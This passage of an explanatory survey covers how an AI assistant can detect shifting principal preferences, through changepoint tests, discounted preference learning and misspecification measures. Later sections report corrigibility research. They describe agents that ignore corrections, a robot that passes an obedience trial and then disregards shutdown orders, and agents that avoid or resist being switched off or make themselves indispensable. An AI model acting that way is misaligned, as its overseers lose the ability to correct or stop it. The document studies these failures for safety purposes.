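The first equation gives T₀ − T₁ = 5. Substituting this into the second gives T₁ − T₂ = 5 + 4 × 5 = 25, and the third then gives T₂ = 5 + 4 × 25 = 105. Adding the three gives T₀ = 135, so the assistant can expect a false alarm about every 135 trips.

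After a real change, the probabilities swap, and the same steps give an average delay of 1.25 + 1.56 + 1.64, or about 4.5 trips. If the alarm goes off at two instead, only the first two terms of each sum remain, so false alarms come every 5 + 25 = 30 trips on average, and the average delay is 1.25 + 1.56, or about 2.8 trips.

| Alarm at | Average trips between false alarms | Average delay after a real change |
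|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2.8 trips |
| 3 | 135 | 4.5 trips |
| 4 | 560 | 6.1 trips |
| 5 | 2,265 | 7.8 trips |

Each step up in the threshold makes false alarms at least four times rarer but adds less than two trips to the delay. The delays apply if the count is zero when the preference changes. If a recent slip has already raised it, the alarm comes sooner.

This way of measuring performance goes back to the statistician Gary Lorden, who proposed in 1971 to fix the average time to a false alarm and then minimize the average delay in the worst case, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. Lorden showed that Page's CUSUM test comes close to the best possible result when false alarms are very rare. Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal by this measure, according to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009).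 But the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure has a shorter average delay when the change comes after a very long stable period. CUSUM is also optimal only if the agent knows how the principal chooses both before and after the change.

### Estimating when the change happened

After an alarm, the agent has to decide which of its old observations still apply. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, gave a method that continuously estimates this. It tracks the run length, which is the time since the last change, and assigns a probability to every possible value. When a new observation arrives, the method takes these steps:

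1. For each possible run length, it calculates how probable the observation is, using only the data from that run.
2. It multiplies this by the probability of the run length and by the chance that the run continues.
3. It adds up the corresponding products for the chance that the run ends, which gives the probability that a new run begins.
4. It rescales the results so that they add up to one.

The hazard rate is the chance that a run ends, and it can depend on how long the run has lasted. For the travel assistant, suppose the chance of a new draw before each trip is always 10%. After a long series of cheap bookings and then three fast ones, there is a 47% chance that the latest draw came just before the first fast booking, a 26% chance that it came later, and a 27% chance that there has been no new draw since the cheap bookings. The assistant's prediction for the next trip averages over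 these possibilities, so it doesn't have to decide when, or whether, the preference changed.

Adams and MacKay tested the method on measurements of the magnetic response of rock, taken while drilling an oil well. The estimated run length dropped to zero at the abrupt shifts that mark a new layer of rock. The method assumes that changes are abrupt and that the state after a change is independent of the state before it. These assumptions may suit rock layers better than people's preferences, since someone who starts to value speed probably still cares somewhat about price.

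The computation needed for each observation also grows with the length of the record. To limit this, the agent can drop run lengths whose probability has become negligible.

### Tests that stay valid at every check

An agent that runs an ordinary significance test after every booking, and stops at the first significant result, raises more false alarms than the test's stated error rate suggests. E-values avoid this problem. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) defines an e-value as a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The simplest example is the Bayes factor, the ratio of an observation's probabilities under two hypotheses.

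A betting example shows how this works. Suppose the assistant starts with $1 and bets all its money on every trip. A fast booking multiplies the money by four, and a cheap one leaves a quarter of it. If the principal still prefers cheap trips and books them 80% of the time, the expected multiple is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1, so the bet is fair and the assistant is unlikely to get rich. Ville's inequality states that the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 1/α is at most α. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example of doubling one's money, which has at most a 50% chance of ever happening in a series of fair bets.

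The assistant has $64 once fast bookings outnumber cheap ones by three. If the preference hasn't changed, the chance of ever reaching $64 is at most 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, however often the assistant checks.

This guarantee is stronger than CUSUM's, because CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. But a bet that starts with the first booking loses three quarters of its value on every cheap trip. After 20 cheap trips, the bet would need 23 fast bookings in a row to reach $64, so the long record again slows correction.

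Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) solve this in *E-detectors* by starting a new $1 bet before every observation and monitoring either the largest bet or the sum of the bets. In the travel example, monitoring the largest bet is the same as running CUSUM, and an alarm at $64 corresponds to a CUSUM alarm at three. The paper proves that setting the alarm at 1/α gives an average of at least 1/α observations between false alarms. For the $64 alarm, this guarantees an average of at least 64 trips, and the actual average is 135.

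The looser guarantee holds under weaker assumptions. It requires only that, while the preference is unchanged, the chance of a fast booking on each trip never exceeds 20%, given everything that came before. The assistant doesn't need to know exactly how often the principal slips, and the slips don't have to be independent. If slips are more common than 20%, the guarantee fails. At 30%, an alarm set at three would go off falsely about once every 44 trips.

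Shin and colleagues tried the method on a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers. They assumed only that no game ends with a margin above 80 points, and they set the detector to allow at most one false alarm per 1,000 games on average. It detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team in 2014.

An agent can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm by splitting one starting stake among all the bets. The delay in detecting a change then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. A long record still slows correction, but far less than it would if the agent assumed fixed preferences.

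### Learning preferences that drift

Many systems give old data less weight instead of testing for a change. If the travel assistant tracks how many more cheap trips than fast ones the person has chosen, and multiplies that lead by 0.9 before each new booking, the lead after 20 cheap trips is 8.8 instead of 20. Six fast choices then bring the odds back to even. A sliding window, which drops everything older than a set age, has a similar effect.

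Most methods for training language models on human preferences assume that those preferences are fixed. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), they do this either by adopting one set of values as a permanent target or by personalizing an assistant to whatever preferences they currently infer.

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) added discounting to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model directly on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Ordinary DPO weights all pairs equally, so outdated judgments look like random errors. The modified method, non-stationary DPO, reduces a pair's weight exponentially with its age. At a discount factor of 0.95 per time step, a pair 50 steps older than the newest one counts about 8% as much.

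The researchers simulated sudden change by labeling the older part of a dataset with one automated judge and the newer part with another. When most labels had changed and the change was recent, the new method predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than methods without discounting. When few or no labels had changed, it did about as well as ordinary DPO. In another test, opinions moved gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The new method's accuracy stayed above 60%, while the accuracy of methods that ignored time fell to around 55%. Adding the time step to the model's prompt without changing the weights made no meaningful difference.

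In some of the tests with a sudden change, the researchers chose the discount factor using the date of the change, which a real system wouldn't know. The choice may not matter much, since accuracy in a small synthetic test stayed above 80% for discount factors between 0.5 and 0.97. A sliding window was more sensitive to its length and worked best when it covered exactly the period since preferences had settled.

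Discounting also discards information that is still correct. A user who starts to want longer answers probably hasn't stopped wanting accurate ones. The method in *PEARL* therefore restores uncertainty only about the features involved in a surprisingly bad prediction. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested it on ratings that 1,500 people gave to responses from 21 language models, with simulated changes in preference. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than discounting and sliding windows. It scored 4 points higher than always choosing the response with the best predicted rating, though the two methods scored about the same when preferences were stable. The method restores uncertainty in about 40% of interactions, which is far too often for a change detector, but a false trigger does little harm because it only makes the program somewhat more willing to try other responses.

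Dueling bandits are a simpler setting that allows mathematical guarantees. In each round, a program offers two options and learns only which one the person prefers. Its regret is how much worse its choices are than always offering the best option at the time. In *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gupta (2021) proved that total regret need not grow faster than about √(S × K × T), where S is the number of times preferences switch, K the number of options and T the number of rounds. Quadrupling the number of switches therefore doubles this bound. For preferences that change continuously, they proved a similar bound based on the total amount of change.

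Earlier algorithms had to know in advance how much preferences would change. *ANACONDA* (2022) aims to remove this requirement and to count only changes that matter. If a person's ranking of two options flips but both are far from the best, what the program offers shouldn't change. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) uses an explicit test for change. Its algorithm starts by assuming that preferences are fixed, then compares later results with its early estimates. If the gap grows too large to be chance, the algorithm switches to a more cautious mode that doesn't assume fixed preferences.

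Agents that keep written notes can use direct corrections. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tested language model agents with simulated users, first on the users' original preferences and then, after further practice, on changed ones. Some agents could ask a question before acting, some received a correction after a mistake, and some had both kinds of feedback.

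| Agent | Household tasks, before and after the change | Shopping, before and after the change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3%, 44.8% | 27.8%, 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1%, 35.7% | 34.4%, 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9%, 68.3% | 38.9%, 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5%, 68.8% | 41.3%, 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the person's preferences changed than an agent with no memory at all. It asked only when it noticed an ambiguity, and it stopped noticing any once it had written a confident note. In the shopping tasks it improved, but less than the agents that received corrections.

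Liang and colleagues also proved that, if a correction reveals the right answer, an agent that updates after its first error following each change makes at most about one mistake per change. The same rule would make the travel assistant change its mind at every slip. But if a principal's explicit corrections are wrong only 1% of the time, raising an alarm at the first one causes a false alarm about once every 100 trips and detects real changes with almost no delay. One explicit correction can therefore provide about as much evidence as four or five ordinary bookings.

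### When detection fails

Gradual or partial change is harder to detect than a sudden switch. The table shows how long the cumulative sum test, with an alarm at three, takes on average to detect the change after the principal's share of fast bookings moves from 20% to another level and stays there.

| New share of fast bookings | Average trips until an alarm |
|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 135 |
| 30% | 44 |
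| 40% | 21 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 80% | 4.5 |

*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) gives the general rule that the number of observations a detector needs grows with the noise divided by the square of the size of the change. Halving the size of the change therefore roughly quadruples the number of observations needed. The detector also needs enough observations from before the change, so if a principal switches after two trips, it may have nothing to compare the new choices with.

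Discounting handles gradual drift better because it doesn't depend on identifying a particular moment of change, but it always lags. *PREFER* (2026) tested two versions of a program that summarizes product reviews according to what each user cares about. One version chose its material partly at random, and the other didn't. When a simulated user's interest moved steadily from one aspect of a product to another, both versions followed late, but the partly random one recovered better.

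Rare evidence is another problem, because these delays are measured in trips. For someone who travels twice a year, 4.5 trips is more than two years, and the preference may have changed again by then. An agent can at least lower its confidence while it waits for evidence. Suppose the 5% chance of a change applies to each month instead of each trip. The assistant's belief in "cheap" then drops from 98% to 64% over a year without bookings. This drop keeps the assistant from treating an old belief as a fresh one, though it doesn't reveal what the principal wants now.

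Some changes in preference leave no trace in a person's choices. Suppose a principal who used to take the train because it was cheap now takes it to reduce emissions. As long as the train is both the cheapest and the cleanest option, each booking is equally probable under either preference. The Bayes factor is 1, so more bookings like these provide no evidence of the change. It becomes detectable only when the two preferences favor different trips, and it also stays hidden if the assistant offers only cheap options.

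A test that looks only at bookings can also raise a false alarm. It will do so when an employer starts paying for travel, even though the principal's preference is the same. If the principal now chooses trips by something outside the hypothesis space, the test may detect the change, but the assistant will still have no correct hypothesis to switch to.

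## When no hypothesis fits and corrections look like mistakes

Suppose the travel assistant's principal cares only about arriving before dark, which neither "prefers cheap" nor "prefers fast" covers. Sometimes the cheap trip arrives in daylight and sometimes the fast one does, so the principal books 11 cheap trips and 9 fast ones. That lead of two puts the odds of "prefers cheap" at 16 to 1, so the assistant is 94% sure of it.

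That hypothesis fits the bookings poorly. A principal who preferred cheap trips and made a mistake one time in five would book nine or more fast trips out of 20 only about 1% of the time. A principal who chose each trip by coin toss would be about 22 times as likely to produce this exact series. The posterior doesn't reflect the poor fit, because Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If every hypothesis made the evidence a thousand times less probable, the posterior would be the same.

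More data makes the problem worse. If the principal books in the same proportions for 200 trips, the lead grows to 20, and the assistant becomes as sure as it would be after 20 cheap trips in a row. A cumulative sum test for change over time doesn't help either. With its alarm threshold set at three, it would go off after about 15 such trips on average, and the assistant would conclude that the principal had switched to preferring speed.

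A posterior therefore ranks hypotheses against each other without showing whether any of them is good. To find out, the agent needs to compare them with something outside its hypothesis space, such as the coin.

### Obeying for a trial period

Milli and colleagues proposed a test for robots that receive orders but may act differently if they expect the person to prefer it. The robot describes each action by features, such as price and speed, and assumes that the action's value to the person is a weighted sum of those features. It estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the person's orders most probable, and uses no prior.

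After one order, the robot has only that order to explain, so if any weights would make the ordered action the best one available, it will settle on such weights and obey. (The proof needs a generous upper limit on the weights, because otherwise larger weights always fit slightly better.) The robot refuses a first order only if no weights could make the action the best choice, and Milli and colleagues call such an order dominated. In their example, three actions have two features each, with values of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). A person who likes the features on balance should order the third action and one who dislikes them should order the first, so the second is never the best choice.

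If dominated orders are rare and the robot's list of features is complete, the robot should agree with nearly every order when it considers that order alone. Frequent disagreement suggests that the person cares about something missing from the list. The test works as follows:

1. For a trial period of B orders, the robot obeys every order.
2. For each of these orders, it works out what it would have done if that had been the first order it ever received.
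3. It calculates its agreement rate: the number of orders that match what it would have done ÷ B.
4. If the rate is below 1 − ε, where ε is a small number chosen in advance, it obeys every later order too. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate of the weights.

Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten actions, ten features and a trial period of ten orders. When the robot's model lacked some of the features, a robot that used the test served the person better than one that didn't. When the model was complete, the two did equally well.

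Missing features did more harm than extra ones. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than it would have with the correct features, but it still did better than one that followed every order literally, and it eventually did as well as possible. A robot with missing features obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than one that followed every order literally. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should err on the side of too many features.

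But a longer list of features also makes the test weaker. If the robot considers only one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values can ever be best, so it will disagree with most orders the person gives for other reasons. With nine features and ten actions whose values are random, every action is almost certain to be best under some set of weights. A robot that lacked one of the ten features in the simulation would therefore agree with every trial order and pass the test.

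The test also assumes that the robot can tell actions apart. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same. Whenever the person orders the good action, the robot's model predicts the order perfectly, so the robot passes the trial. It then performs the bad action every time. If the good action was to shut down, the robot will ignore that instruction from then on.

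### Measuring how well any hypothesis fits

A robot can also learn the wrong lesson from a correction it doesn't understand. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe a person who pushes a robot arm away from their body. The robot doesn't represent distance from people, but it does represent distance from the table, which the push also changes, so it infers that the person wants it to carry things closer to the table.

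In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues have the robot infer the reliability parameter β along with the person's preference, instead of fixing β in advance. The robot keeps a probability for every combination of a preference and a value of β. If some preference explains the person's behavior well, the combination of that preference and a high β becomes the most probable. If none does, low values of β become the most probable, because the behavior looks random under every preference. They call this estimate of β the robot's situational confidence. Behavior is weaker evidence about preferences when β is low, so the robot learns less from it when the fit is poor.

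In the 2020 experiments, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to show | Did the robot consider it? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | The right preference with high confidence in 10 of 12 cases |
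| Keep away from the person's body | No | No clear preference, with very low confidence |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | In some cases, to avoid the laptop, with high confidence |
| Stay close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

In the third case, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so a wrong hypothesis explained them well. In the fourth case, the robot added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path by that measure was to drop straight to the table and then slide along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is a sensible way to move coffee, but the robot treated this as a series of mistakes.

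The full calculation is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is pushing it. For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues therefore used a shortcut based on effort:

estimated β = k ÷ [2λ × (actual push² − smallest sufficient push²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. The smallest sufficient push is the weakest one that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. Suppose the weakest push that would have lowered the cup as far as the person did is 3 units straight down. If the person pushed with 3.5 units, the difference between the squares of the two pushes is 3.25. If they pushed with 5 units, mostly sideways, they were probably trying to change something other than the height. The difference is then 16, and the estimated β is about five times lower.

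The robot then uses earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew to convert this estimate into a probability that it understood the correction. It multiplies its usual change in the weights by that probability.

In a study with 12 participants, Bobu and colleagues compared this method with one that learned fully from every push. The methods performed about equally well in the two tasks where participants corrected a feature in the robot's model. In the other two tasks, the feature was missing from the model, and the cautious robot ended up significantly closer to the behavior participants had been asked to teach. Participants also reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes. However, they didn't rate the cautious robot as understanding the task any better, and the method couldn't have taught it the missing feature.

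### When a valid correction looks like a mistake

The 2020 paper suggests that a robot with low situational confidence could either stop and ask what the person means, or ignore the correction and carry on. If it carries on, it avoids learning the wrong lesson but also keeps its old belief, so a person who pushed it away from their body will find it just as close the next time.

Corrections can look like mistakes even when the right hypothesis is available. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that its principal prefers aisle seats to window seats. It is also 90% sure that the principal is reliable, meaning they choose the seat they prefer 90% of the time, and it sees a 10% chance that the principal is erratic and chooses at random. The principal now changes every aisle seat the assistant books to a window seat.

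If the assistant took the principal's reliability for granted, each correction would multiply the odds of "window" by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become 729 to 99 after three corrections, so the assistant would then be 88% sure of "window".

If the assistant is uncertain about reliability, it has to consider four combinations. The table shows their unnormalized weights before and after two corrections.

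| Combination | Starting probability | Chance of each window choice | Weight after two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers aisle, reliable | 0.891 | 0.1 | 0.0089 |
| Prefers aisle, erratic | 0.099 | 0.5 | 0.0248 |
| Prefers window, reliable | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.0073 |
| Prefers window, erratic | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0003 |

The best explanation after two corrections is that the principal prefers the aisle and is erratic. Continuing the calculation gives:

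| Corrections in a row | Belief in "window" if reliability is fixed | Belief in "window" if reliability is uncertain | Belief that the principal is erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 8% | 6% | 34% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 61% |
| 3 | 88% | 34% | 63% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 49% | 51% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 63% | 37% |

The assistant now needs five corrections instead of three, and after the second, third and fourth it thinks the principal is probably erratic, although the principal has been consistent. Once "prefers aisle, erratic" is the main alternative, each correction multiplies the odds of "window" by only 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. The delay grows with the assistant's initial confidence. If it had started 99.9% sure of "aisle", it would need four corrections with fixed reliability and nine with uncertain reliability.

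The caution does make the assistant less likely to infer a false preference from random choices. Suppose the principal prefers the aisle but picks seats at random. Over ten choices, the assistant that takes reliability for granted has a 34% chance of concluding at some point that the principal prefers the window. For the assistant that is uncertain about reliability, the chance is about 5%.

In this example the assistant eventually corrects itself because it keeps all the evidence. Suppose it ignored any correction that would leave it thinking the principal was more likely erratic than not. It would accept the first correction and ignore the second. Ignoring the second would leave its beliefs unchanged, so it would ignore the third and every later one for the same reason, and its belief in "window" would stay at 6%. The warning rule in the 2020 paper avoids this problem because it applies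 only when every hypothesis fits badly, and "window" fits these corrections well.

### Misreading evidence against a belief

Economists have studied a related bias in people. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same studies on whether it deters crime. Both groups became more convinced of their original view. The assistant in the seat example is less biased than these people were, since every window choice makes it at least slightly more confident in "window".

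Rabin and Schrag model the bias with two hypotheses that start out equally likely. The agent receives signals, each of which points to the true hypothesis with a probability r above one half. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis the agent currently favors, there is a probability q that the agent misreads it as support. The agent is unaware of these misreadings and otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

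On average, such an agent is overconfident. It can even favor a hypothesis that is probably false, given what it has perceived. Suppose r is 0.75, q is 0.95, and the agent has perceived four signals for A and three for B. It puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favor of A. An observer who knew about the bias would put them at only 0.63 to 1, because most of the apparent support for A could be misread support for B, while the signals the agent perceived as contradicting its view must be genuine. At these values, the agent has only a little more than a 0.5% chance of perceiving signals mixed enough to leave it probably wrong. With 50 signals, an r of 0.6 and a q of 0.5, the chance is 27%.

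An agent that has recently changed its mind tends to be underconfident instead, because it misread some of the evidence for its new view while it still held the old one.

If the bias is strong enough, even unlimited evidence may not correct a mistake. While the agent favors the false hypothesis, it perceives support for it with probability (1 − r) + qr. The false belief tends to grow stronger if this probability is more than one half, which happens when q is greater than 1 − 1 ÷ (2r). If signals are right 80% of the time, that threshold is 37.5%.

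For example, suppose the travel assistant starts with no opinion and misreads half of the bookings that contradict its current view. If it wrongly favors "fast", it reads a booking as support with probability 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. From a lead of one booking, it then has a 1 in 3 chance of never returning to even odds. If it rightly favors "cheap", it reads a booking as support 90% of the time, and its chance of never returning is 8 in 9. Since the first booking is misleading 20% of the time, the assistant has about a 9% chance of ending up permanently convinced of the wrong preference, compared with zero without the bias.

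### Separating preferences from mistakes

In the seat example, the principal was either reliable or random. Suppose the assistant also considers a perverse principal, who 90% of the time picks the seat they don't want, and assigns probabilities of 90% to reliable, 9% to random and 1% to perverse. A perverse principal who prefers the aisle chooses window seats exactly as often as a reliable one who prefers the window, so window choices can't change the odds between these two explanations. The perverse explanation starts at 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 and the reliable one at 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. As window choices accumulate, the assistant's belief in "window" will therefore approach 47.6% and never pass one half.

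In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this problem. Any behavior is compatible with many combinations of a preference and a way of acting on it. For example, a person who rationally pursues a preference behaves the same way as a person who has the opposite preference and always does what satisfies it least. Unlike the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, this one remains even if the agent sees how the person would behave in every situation.

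Favoring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't reliably separate their goals from their mistakes. "Wants the opposite and always chooses badly" is hardly more complicated than "wants this and chooses well", and a realistic account of a person, with particular goals and particular biases, is much more complicated than either. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore concluded that an agent also needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which it can't derive from behavior alone.

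Designers can reasonably rule out perverse principals, but they can't rule out every systematic mistake. For example, an agent can treat the dieter's regret after dessert as a sign of a mistake only if its designers have built in that assumption.

### Whether uncertainty makes an agent defer

An agent that suspects a correction is a mistake still has to decide whether to follow it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied this choice in *The Off-Switch Game*. In the game, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure whether the action is good for them.

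Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always makes the right decision, they allow the action only when it is good, so letting them decide is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The paper proves that deferring to such a person is never worse than acting immediately or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

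The result changes if the person makes mistakes. If they make the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

Deferring is worth more than 4 as long as the person is wrong less than a third of the time. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting immediately is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 2% of the time. Even the reliable principal in the seat example, who is wrong 10% of the time, would not meet that threshold. An agent can therefore stop deferring when it is too confident in its own belief and also mistakenly concludes that the person who keeps correcting it is erratic.

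Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that refusing to defer is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Their calculations for imperfect people assume that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers people who can't see everything the robot sees. Such a person can reason perfectly and still stop an action that would have helped them, which gives the robot another reason not to ask.

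The robot's reason to defer also disappears as it learns. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts their dispute with Stuart Russell's research center at Berkeley, where the off-switch game originated. It imagines an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is unsure only about the color. The AI has a reason to listen to people only until it learns the color. Nothing they say about colors would make it doubt that they want paperclips.

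If the agent's hypothesis space contains the truth, the agent will know what people want by the time it stops deferring to them, so the loss of deference is not a serious problem. If the truth is missing, the agent becomes sure of something false and then has no reason to accept correction. An agent that expects to learn the remaining details later may even have a reason to avoid being switched off now. Making the agent believe that people's behavior reveals nothing about what they want would not solve this, because an attempt to switch it off would then reveal nothing either, and the agent would have no reason to allow the shutdown.

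Carey showed that an ordinary programming error can have the same effect. In one of his games, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 to the person, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or -50, depending on the person's preferences. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the agent expects to gain 54 where the person would lose 50. The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person orders. In half of these cases, or 5% of all games, the person loses 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 per game and outweighs anything they can gain in the other games.

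Giving the person a way to order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects to do better by ignoring it. Carey then considered several fixes:

- **Programming the agent to obey any shutdown order.** The person can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it does anything else, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the agent can avoid situations in which the person can give the order, the faulty agent will.
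- **Rewarding the agent for shutting down.** This makes the agent shut down even when it is working properly.
- **Compensating the agent for whatever it expects to lose by shutting down.** This works if avoiding the order costs the agent something, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit.

The off-switch theorem doesn't rule out these failures because it assumes that the agent's beliefs are sound, which excludes the cases where a shutdown order matters most.

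### Richer models and unconditional obedience

One response, supported by Milli and colleagues' simulations, is to give the agent a richer hypothesis space. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could start with a simple model and switch to a more expressive one when its situational confidence is low under every hypothesis. A more expressive model needs more data and computation. It also nearly always contains a hypothesis that explains a single correction, so the agent can mistake a missing hypothesis for a little noise. Only many varied corrections can reveal that no single hypothesis explains them all. Even then, the method can't determine whether the model lacks the person's preference or is wrong about how people choose.

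Carey doubts that a richer model can be enough. Bayesian reasoning over every possible set of values would take far too much computation, so designers have to use approximations, any of which could contain an error. He argues instead for a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for programmers to verify and works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The agent must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and some incentive to keep it.

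Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a form of deference that doesn't require the agent to have learned the person's values correctly. An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

1. **Obedience:** if the person asks it to shut down, it does.
2. **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing would be worse for them than stopping.
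3. **Caution:** shutting the agent down would not leave the person worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

The third condition prevents the agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent that meets all three conditions does the person no harm on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the person asks the agent to stop, and it does. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which caution guarantees is acceptable.

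The guarantee requires someone to supervise the agent constantly. Vigilance and caution also depend on what is good for the person, so a designer who builds them in has to approximate part of what the agent was supposed to learn. Carey and Everitt wrote that no existing algorithm gave agents an incentive to accept correction in all plausible toy examples.

Obedience also protects the person without repairing the agent's model. An assistant that changes a seat whenever its principal asks will always end up with the right seat. But if the assistant is as unsure of the principal's reliability as in the earlier example, the principal will have to ask five times before it books a window seat unprompted.

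## Agents that stop collecting evidence against their own beliefs

Suppose the assistant offers one trip at a time and the principal approves or refuses it, rather than choosing between a cheap trip and a fast one as in most of the earlier travel examples. The principal approves 60% of cheap trips and 80% of fast ones, so the assistant would do best to offer fast trips, but it doesn't know either rate. For each kind of trip, it starts by treating every approval rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and it always offers the kind with the higher estimated rate.

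With this prior, Bayes' rule gives a simple estimate of the approval rate for each kind of trip:

estimate = (approvals + 1) ÷ (offers + 2)

Both estimates start at one half, and the assistant happens to try a fast trip first. The principal has a 20% chance of refusing it. If that happens, the estimate for fast trips falls to one third, while the estimate for cheap trips stays at one half. The assistant then switches to cheap trips and won't offer a fast one again unless its estimate for cheap trips also falls to one third.

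To find out how likely that is, give the cheap trips a score that starts at zero, rises by two with each approval and falls by one with each refusal. The estimate reaches one third when the score first reaches −1. Let r be the chance that the score ever drops one point below its present level. There is a 0.4 chance that the principal refuses the next cheap trip, which causes the drop at once. There is a 0.6 chance of an approval, after which the score has to drop by three points, one at a time, and each of those drops has a chance of r:

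r = 0.4 + 0.6r³

This equation has two solutions between 0 and 1: 0.457 and 1. The score rises by an average of 0.8 per offer, so a drop isn't certain and the correct solution is 0.457. The estimate for cheap trips therefore stays above one third forever with a probability of 1 − 0.457, or about 0.54. Multiplying by the 0.2 chance of a refusal at the start gives about 11%. Some assistants also get stuck after an approval followed by several refusals, so at least that share of assistants like this one end up offering only cheap trips.

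An assistant stuck in this way keeps learning about cheap trips, and after a thousand of them it will know that the principal approves about 60%. Its estimate for fast trips stays at one third, based on a single refusal. The belief that cheap trips are the better offer is self-confirming, meaning that it is wrong but correctly predicts everything the assistant observes while acting on it. Out of every five trips offered, the principal approves one fewer than they would if the assistant offered fast trips.

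If the assistant instead overestimated the approval rate for cheap trips, it would offer them, see the refusals and correct the estimate. The error can go untested only when the assistant underestimates an option, because it may then stop offering it.

The assistant's evidence is endogenous, meaning that it depends on what the assistant offers. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, note that statisticians have done most of the work on learning from data that the learner can't influence, while economists have studied learning from data that the learner's own actions generate. The tests for change and poor fit in the preceding sections are little help here. The principal approves cheap trips as often as the assistant expects, so a cumulative sum test finds no discrepancy.

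### Why patience doesn't guarantee learning

The assistant in this example considers only the next trip. One that also considered later ones might occasionally offer a fast trip to gain information. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild showed that a seller choosing among a finite set of prices may never learn how demand depends on price, even if it weighs such experiments correctly (recounted in Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010, *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*). Rothschild treated pricing as a bandit problem because the seller sees results only for the prices it charges.

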